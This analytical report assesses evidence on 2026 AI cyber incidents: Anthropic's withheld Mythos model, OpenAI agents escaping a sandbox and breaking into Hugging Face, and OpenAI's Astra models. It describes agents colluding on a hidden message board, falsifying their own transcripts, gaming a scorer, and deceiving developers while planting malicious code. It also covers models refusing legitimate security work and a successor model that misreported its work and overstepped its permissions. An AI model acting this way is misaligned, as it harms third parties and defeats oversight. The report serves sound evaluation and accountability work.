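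Cloudflare also acknowledged that using the model took human and technical effort. Models asked to find flaws will report some even if none exist, and in Cloudflare's tests the speculative reports far outnumbered the solid ones. Mythos Preview did better, but Cloudflare still relied on a multi-stage pipeline in which one AI agent tried to disprove another's findings. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the flaw but broke something else. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs this way, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own post doesn't give a false-positive rate.

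The partners knew their own code, so they could judge the findings better than almost anyone, but they also had a stake in the results. Anthropic had given them a model their competitors could not use, and Cloudflare ended its post by pointing out that its products defend against the kind of attack it had described. That stake makes Cloudflare's admission that other models found many of the same bugs more credible.

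Several sceptics argued that much smaller models could do what Mythos Preview had done. The security researcher Schneier (2026) said in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many were just as capable. The main evidence came from Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE. According to Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Fort tested eight cheaper models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight found it. Newport added that the head of Hugging Face had reported a similar result.

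A reader's comment below Newport's article pointed out a serious limitation of AISLE's experiment, which AISLE itself had acknowledged. AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints about what to consider. Mythos Preview had searched whole programs, which is much harder than recognising a flaw in code that someone else has picked out. AISLE had already argued that a well-designed search system would narrow the code down in much the same way, but the commenter noted that it had not demonstrated this. The commenter also said that the head of Hugging Face was only quoting AISLE's experiment, in which case Newport had counted one piece of evidence twice.

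AISLE's experiment shows that some of the skill Anthropic advertised was already widely available. It cannot show that the small models would have found the flaw unaided, and it did not test their ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about this ability in Mythos Preview. Cloudflare also saw the clearest difference in this ability.

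### The UK institute's simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had no stake in Anthropic's sales and could test the model directly. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but a real intruder has to carry out many steps in sequence, so AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

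Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished the simulation before. In May, AISI tested a version saved later in the model's development, which finished 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time by chance. But the later version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

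AISI said its April test had limits. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results left open whether the model could break into a well-defended one. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Because AISI built the network itself, the test also could not show whether Mythos Preview had really found thousands of new flaws in real software. The test is still useful because a body independent of Anthropic found an ability no earlier model had shown.

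### Whether Anthropic needed to withhold it

By the summer it was hard to deny that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws. Whether Anthropic had to withhold it also depends on what attackers could have done with a public version, what other tools they could have used, and whether Anthropic could have released the model with adequate safeguards.

The best argument for the restriction is the backlog of unpatched flaws. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anyone with the model could have rediscovered the rest, and Anthropic engineers with no security training had obtained working attacks from it overnight. The version the partners used also lacked the extra safeguards of public models, so releasing it to everyone would have been reckless. Cloudflare found that this version sometimes refused legitimate security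 work on its own, but might agree if the user rephrased the request.

However, on the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, which it also planned to limit to selected companies. Anthropic's restriction might therefore have given defenders some time, but only if other developers also restricted their models. By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was generally available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

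This is a good objection to the more apocalyptic reactions, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards and the partners' version of Mythos Preview did not. The lack of a catastrophe suggests that a developer could release a model of roughly this ability behind safeguards, but does not show what would have happened without them. The dispute between Anthropic's critics and defenders therefore depends on whether the company could have built good enough safeguards by April. An outsider would need internal test results to judge that.

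The restriction was imperfect. An outside group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, partly through a member who had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026). Anthropic also kept widening access, adding about 150 organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A restriction can reduce misuse without stopping all of it, but each additional user makes a leak more likely.

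It is hard to judge from what Anthropic gave up whether its safety reasons were sincere. It lost sales to the public but could still sell to large companies, at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The $100 million in free usage probably cost Anthropic less than that, since it was giving away its own service. Anthropic also received enormous attention, and within days the heads of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had called bank executives to a meeting about the model. Martin said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that organisations rarely suffer commercially by predicting calamity. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said in the same article that security officers and vendors also have reason to stress the worst case. Both considered the model a significant advance, though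 Swire said many of his colleagues had expected about as much.

The AI researcher Div Garg told Mashable that Anthropic arguably didn't have to announce the model publicly, but that limiting access was exactly what a company in its position should do. On this view, the publicity may have been self-serving even if the restriction was right.

### Claude Fable 5 and the missing answers

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class. Less than three weeks later, it released one, Claude Fable 5, which was a public version of the new Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, so this did not break a promise. But most of the serious flaws it had reported were still unpatched, so the safety of the release depended mainly on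 the safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether these had improved very quickly or had been nearly ready when Anthropic said that nobody had them.

Outside evaluators could now use a public version, Fable 5, but they struggled to measure it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how automatic filters screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged prompts went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who read just the answers could not tell which model had written them. Evaluators who connected their own software directly to the model got a refusal when a prompt was flagged, unless they had chosen to let Opus 4.8 try it.

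How evaluators handled refusals could greatly change a score. Vals AI, a company that tests models, gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The first score combines two models' answers, and the second measures the filters as much as the model's knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required permission to keep users' prompts for 30 days and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

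Fable 5 was almost useless for checking Anthropic's original claim. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. This is some evidence that the filters worked, at least against ordinary test questions. But the public could not measure the hacking ability that was supposed to justify the filters, and Mythos 5, the version without these filters, was not publicly available.

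Anthropic had also deliberately made some of Fable 5's safeguards invisible to users. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, it said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, so they must be more robust. It had used invisible ones to release the model sooner, even though users would not know when they intervened. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to show users every time a safeguard intervened.

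Anthropic then temporarily withdrew its latest Claude models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* mentions the withdrawal and anticipates the return of Fable 5, but does not say why the models were withdrawn or whether anyone outside the company had demanded it. Without a stated reason, the withdrawal is not evidence that the models were dangerous or that Anthropic was being cautious. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer filters for those who qualify, and moved the members of Project Glasswing into one of the tiers.

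## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic's partners and the British institute tested what Mythos Preview could do when told to attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then let three outside researchers spend six days with its records. The researchers worked out in detail what the agents had done, but the agreed terms of their investigation did not cover how the models had come to behave this way or why OpenAI had been slow to notice.

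### From the first warnings to the reports

An agent is a language model that can run commands and work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. It had switched off the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure everything the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet.

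OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several warnings before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

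| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link publicly |
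| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with the outside investigators |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had compiled their records separately, so the match was much stronger evidence of OpenAI's involvement than either company's account alone.

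### What a victim can know

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was strong evidence that an intrusion had happened. The company held the logs of its own machines, which recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It would also have risked a great deal by inventing an attack, since it was admitting a security failure to its customers, had called in forensic specialists and had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company also said that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack and that it had used an open-weight model instead. Its business is hosting such models, but that interest explains at most why it included this detail.

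The disclosure was much weaker evidence about the cause. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* aptly called it "the victim's view". Hugging Face could see commands arriving but not who or what had sent them. It correctly inferred that an autonomous system was running the attack, but wrongly suggested that the model behind it was either a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions. The agents belonged to a developer that was testing its own models. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown what instructions the agents had received.

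A victim can also misjudge the extent of an attack. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted, which datasets were involved and what role third parties played.

OpenAI knew more about the cause, but its first account also needed revision. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions and that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert that led to this discovery came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The statement also described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.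 Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to publish its side of the story.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, carried out the outside investigation with help from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's methods and findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

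The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the question about the benchmark. METR took no fee, but OpenAI provided free use of its models for the analysis. The investigators valued that use at about $400,000.

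OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, each recording an agent's commands, their results, and the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the message board.

On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that its selection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

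OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected them by searching for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact commands that had posted them. They believed they had also found which agents had posted another six. From this, they estimated they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

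This was a good test because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so the investigators could use one to find gaps in the other. However, OpenAI had supplied both, so the test was better at catching careless selection than determined deception. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. The two-day investigation OpenAI first planned would have missed this.

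The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not search the company's systems themselves. For some facts they could not establish alone, they relied on attestations, which are formal assurances from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI attested that it had not removed anything from the transcripts.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though it had agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The report therefore opens by stating that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The investigators could not honestly have published that sentence if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important. The noted redactions include details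 of how OpenAI had trained and used the research prototype. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than a hundred.

### What the agents did

ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken that way, which they did not intend. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

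About 1,200 agents found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They shared discoveries, assigned work to one another and developed rules for vetoing risky steps. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

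The research prototype powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, powered about 5%. These shares do not show that the prototype was more prone to attack, because Wijk and colleagues give only a rough total of the agents OpenAI had launched across all models, without a count for each model.

OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for test solutions. The investigators concluded that most of the agents, according to their own written reasoning, broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not use this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring software to inspect their transcripts and fail any agent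 that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had never set up this inspection, and the agents could have scored full marks with the flags they already had.

The evidence for this motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. An AI analysis of their reasoning found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. In that analysis, learning about the scorer was the main purpose for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main purpose for about 30. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete but had some basis. The investigators did not have time to check the AI analysis carefully.

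The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this seldom restrained them. However, one declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

### Missing, falsified and machine-read evidence

The investigators could not run the research prototype. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that the investigators could only read about what the prototype had done. They could not test whether its behaviour changed when they repeated the situation with a solvable task or without the message board.

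Some of the records were also false. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained such substitutions. All the substitutions that investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. This is mildly reassuring, because the investigators would have expected to see intermediate attempts if agents had gone on to falsify records on a large scale. But a successful forgery would be hard to spot, and the automated search had missed some of the simple ones.

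The message board may have had a similar problem, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete messages. The investigators thought agents were unlikely to have altered the board much, because every attempt they saw had failed. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check whether agents had altered it that day.

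The third difficulty was the volume of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Other agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. It missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

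Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out.

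This matters more for some findings than for others. The figure of about 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts found by a plain text search, which did not depend on Sol's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers and the account of motive depend on Sol's reading, although the investigators checked excerpts themselves. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans deserves the most caution, because Sol's known bias would have made deception look rarer than it was. OpenAI's researchers said they had found nothing notable in their own monitoring either, but they had not finished it.

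### Who set the terms

Critics objected that OpenAI had controlled the investigation throughout. The company chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the records and could remove passages from the report. It could also decline to invite METR or Redwood next time. The critics thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. One critic wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

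Wijk and colleagues had conceded part of this in their report. They wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. They also pointed out that OpenAI had been forthcoming, had invited them back twice, and had supplied more data when they showed that the first selection was inadequate. They thought this set a strong precedent.

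OpenAI does not appear to have censored the report heavily, since it says that hundreds of the company's agents knowingly attacked another business and corrects OpenAI's account of why. The critics' objection to the investigation's scope is stronger. The missed alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but the seven questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public knows about that alert only because OpenAI admitted to it, and no outsider has established whether OpenAI missed other warnings.

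The investigators also could not examine a later episode, because the period they covered ended on 13 July. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents took control of part of the company's computing infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different research model, from the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI was about to release. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI had stated in July that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement is consistent with the later report, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the problem had nothing to do with OpenAI's next product.

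### Finding the cause

METR had called for more thorough investigations just before its work at OpenAI began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. To find an incident's root cause, those researchers would need several kinds of access, most of which the August investigators lacked or had only in part.

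| Access | What it could show | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations, and how much further the models would go in others | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype |
| Full transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | What the agents did, in what order, and whether they hid it | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July |
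| Staff interviews | Which safeguards were on, and how staff built the tests and compiled the records | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | How often similar behaviour occurred in training, and whether training rewarded it | No access |
| Ablation experiments | Whether particular training data caused the behaviour | No access |

An ablation experiment trains a model without part of the original's training data and compares the two models. It is the most demanding item in the table, but it may be the only one that could determine what caused the attack on Hugging Face, because the published evidence fits at least three explanations.

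The investigators answered OpenAI's question about the benchmark by saying that impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI adds in its technical report that it had trained the research prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that this training overlapped with the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model according to how its attempts score. If agents in those training runs scored better by using the board, training may have taught the prototype to look for one.

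A search of the training data could show how often that happened, but not how much difference it made, since a persistent model with an impossible task might have found the board anyway. To measure the difference, OpenAI could train a second version of the prototype without the affected runs and put both versions through the same test 100 times. If, to use invented numbers, the original joined an attack 90 times and the new version 10 times, the affected runs would be the main cause, and removing them would be a promising remedy. If the new version still joined 85 times, OpenAI would have to look for another cause. It could then test the effect of the benchmark, without retraining, by giving the original only solvable tasks.

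METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI has kept the research prototype in restricted storage, so it could still let outsiders run these tests.

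## OpenAI's restriction of Astra and shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was still investigating the attack on Hugging Face when it warned the public about its next model, Astra, on 7 August 2026. It released Astra less than four weeks later with limits on its use for hacking, and at the end of September it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its abilities and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Outsiders could check a good part of the claim about Astra's abilities but almost none of the claim about its successor's behaviour.

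### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical if it can turn zero-days of every severity into working attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or which defences make a system hardened.

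OpenAI reached its August conclusion the night before announcing it, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It gave no scores, named no benchmarks and did not say which condition Astra might meet. The phrase "cannot rule out" describes OpenAI's evidence, and it would have been honest whether the company thought Critical ability was 10% or 70% likely, so an outsider could hardly refute it. This uncertainty was still a sensible reason to take precautions, because a company that waits for proof runs the model under weaker controls in the meantime.

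On 1 September OpenAI made a claim about the model itself that could turn out to be false, and published some evidence for it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models must turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a private version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two zero-days during the test.

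The finding depends most on two experiments in which OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas. Astra could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra adapted the attack to that release in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it found a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

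These experiments are good evidence that Astra could work without human guidance, but they covered only two targets, which is weak evidence for a claim about "many" systems. OpenAI withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some users might still be running unpatched versions. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it weakens as the makers fix the flaws.

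### What stopped and who got the model

In August OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights. OpenAI wrote in another post that some training and evaluations already met the strictest requirements. "A significant number of workloads" remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. They would move safety work first. OpenAI gave no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause affected a tenth of the work on Astra or most of it.

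OpenAI was already slowing down for other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. This shows that OpenAI told the government much the same as it told the public, but outsiders cannot tell from this how long the delay was, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

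When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, it limited the model's use for advanced security work to a small group of testers. It planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version with stronger protections against misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

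Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, whereas OpenAI released Astra and tried to block its most dangerous uses. OpenAI's justification therefore depends more on whether its safeguards work. OpenAI's leaders decided the safeguards were sufficient after reading an internal Safeguards Report, and the public got a summary of that report.

### Outside evidence on Astra's abilities

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date phone, among other products. These results are strong outside support for OpenAI's claim that Astra's abilities had risen sharply.

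However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and both of OpenAI's conditions for Critical require hardened targets. The two companies' results can still be compatible, because OpenAI's tests may have allowed more time or used different targets. Irregular's attack on a browser worked with the browser's sandbox turned off, while OpenAI says its own experiment produced an attack that escaped the sandbox. OpenAI's browser experiment took 41 hours in all, and Irregular does not say how long Astra worked on each challenge.

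OpenAI may well be right that Astra is Critical, but Irregular did not confirm the successful attacks that the finding depends on. The makers of the browser and the operating system could more easily confirm them, because OpenAI sent them reports of the flaws, but each could confirm only the attacks on its own product. Somebody would still have to decide whether those attacks, together with the other zero-days, amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

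### Attacks that nobody requested

Britain's AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its instructions. It gave difficult hacking exercises to a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's standard safeguards turned off. In some runs, Astra attempted a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive developers, and first made honest contributions to win their trust.

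According to the system card, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI published its own account on 28 September. Citing this account, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. The 12% and 29.2% figures may cover different sets of runs or count different things, so they are not evidence that Astra got worse during September. As of late October, AISI's blog listed no newer post devoted to Astra.

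The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol matters because the system card had not included Sol's rate on this test. OpenAI had called Astra better aligned than Sol. Its own tests supported that, as did a three-day evaluation by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage.

| Test | Run by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved challenges on real systems, out of 226 | Irregular | 86 | 34 |
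| Attacked a forbidden target placed near a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour, in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 34 | 73 |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo | 0.17% | 36% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack nobody had requested | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra did better than Sol in three of the four tests of behaviour and much worse in AISI's. This may be because a more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts, or because good behaviour in one situation carries over poorly to others. OpenAI had trained Astra not to cheat or take unauthorised actions, and its test with forbidden targets included only two of them. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, objected to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from "mundane use case tests". OpenAI partly moved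 towards this view on 9 September, when it added to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed this, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before real security incidents. Agents that AISI was testing had also taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an examination of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Models can therefore attack real targets, although AISI had not shown that Astra would.

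None of this shows that Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. The threshold concerns what a model can achieve, but AISI measured what Astra would try. Other language models produced every response in AISI's simulation, so Astra never had to defeat a real defence. A model could attack constantly and still be too weak to break into a hardened system. AISI's results do support OpenAI's other reason for strict controls, that Astra might cause harm even when no user wanted it to.

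### Whether the slowdown came too late

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asked whether OpenAI had acted too late. In the preceding weeks, agents in OpenAI's evaluations had escaped their test environments at least three times. OpenAI answered that Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. It later added that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the attack, according to retrospective tests.

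This answer does not meet the whole objection. OpenAI had switched those safeguards off for the evaluation, so the danger came from its internal testing, and it tightened the controls on that testing only after they had failed. OpenAI later disclosed in its technical report that a research model from Astra's family had helped seize part of the company's infrastructure on 19 July, nearly three weeks before the announcement. A developer that imposes its strictest controls only after a worrying test result has to run that test under weaker ones. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by treating each new model as Critical until tests suggested otherwise.

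The Next Web also observed that OpenAI was asking the world to trust it to slow down on its own. In August, outsiders had to trust OpenAI about the evidence too, since it had published no benchmark results for Astra. By September it had reported results on several public benchmarks, but some of its most informative tests remained private. OpenAI had good reasons not to publish these tests, since models can learn the answers to a public benchmark during training and some of the private tests contain unfixed flaws. But it could still let an evaluator inspect them in confidence.

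### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the company announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

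The details come mainly from the *Wall Street Journal*, which interviewed Jain. According to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests and was more deceptive. It sometimes gave users false accounts of what it had or had not done. It also carried on with some tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a difficult balance between pushing through obstacles and staying within permissions.

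Several outlets carried this story, but they were largely repeating one newspaper's interview with one OpenAI employee, so their agreement adds little evidence. None of the articles gives a score for GPT-6.1 Astra, names a test it failed, or mentions an outsider who saw the results. Some place AISI's findings about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, beside the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and call both models "Astra". Readers could wrongly conclude that the British institute had confirmed OpenAI's decision.

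OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's October release but kept the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problems, and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

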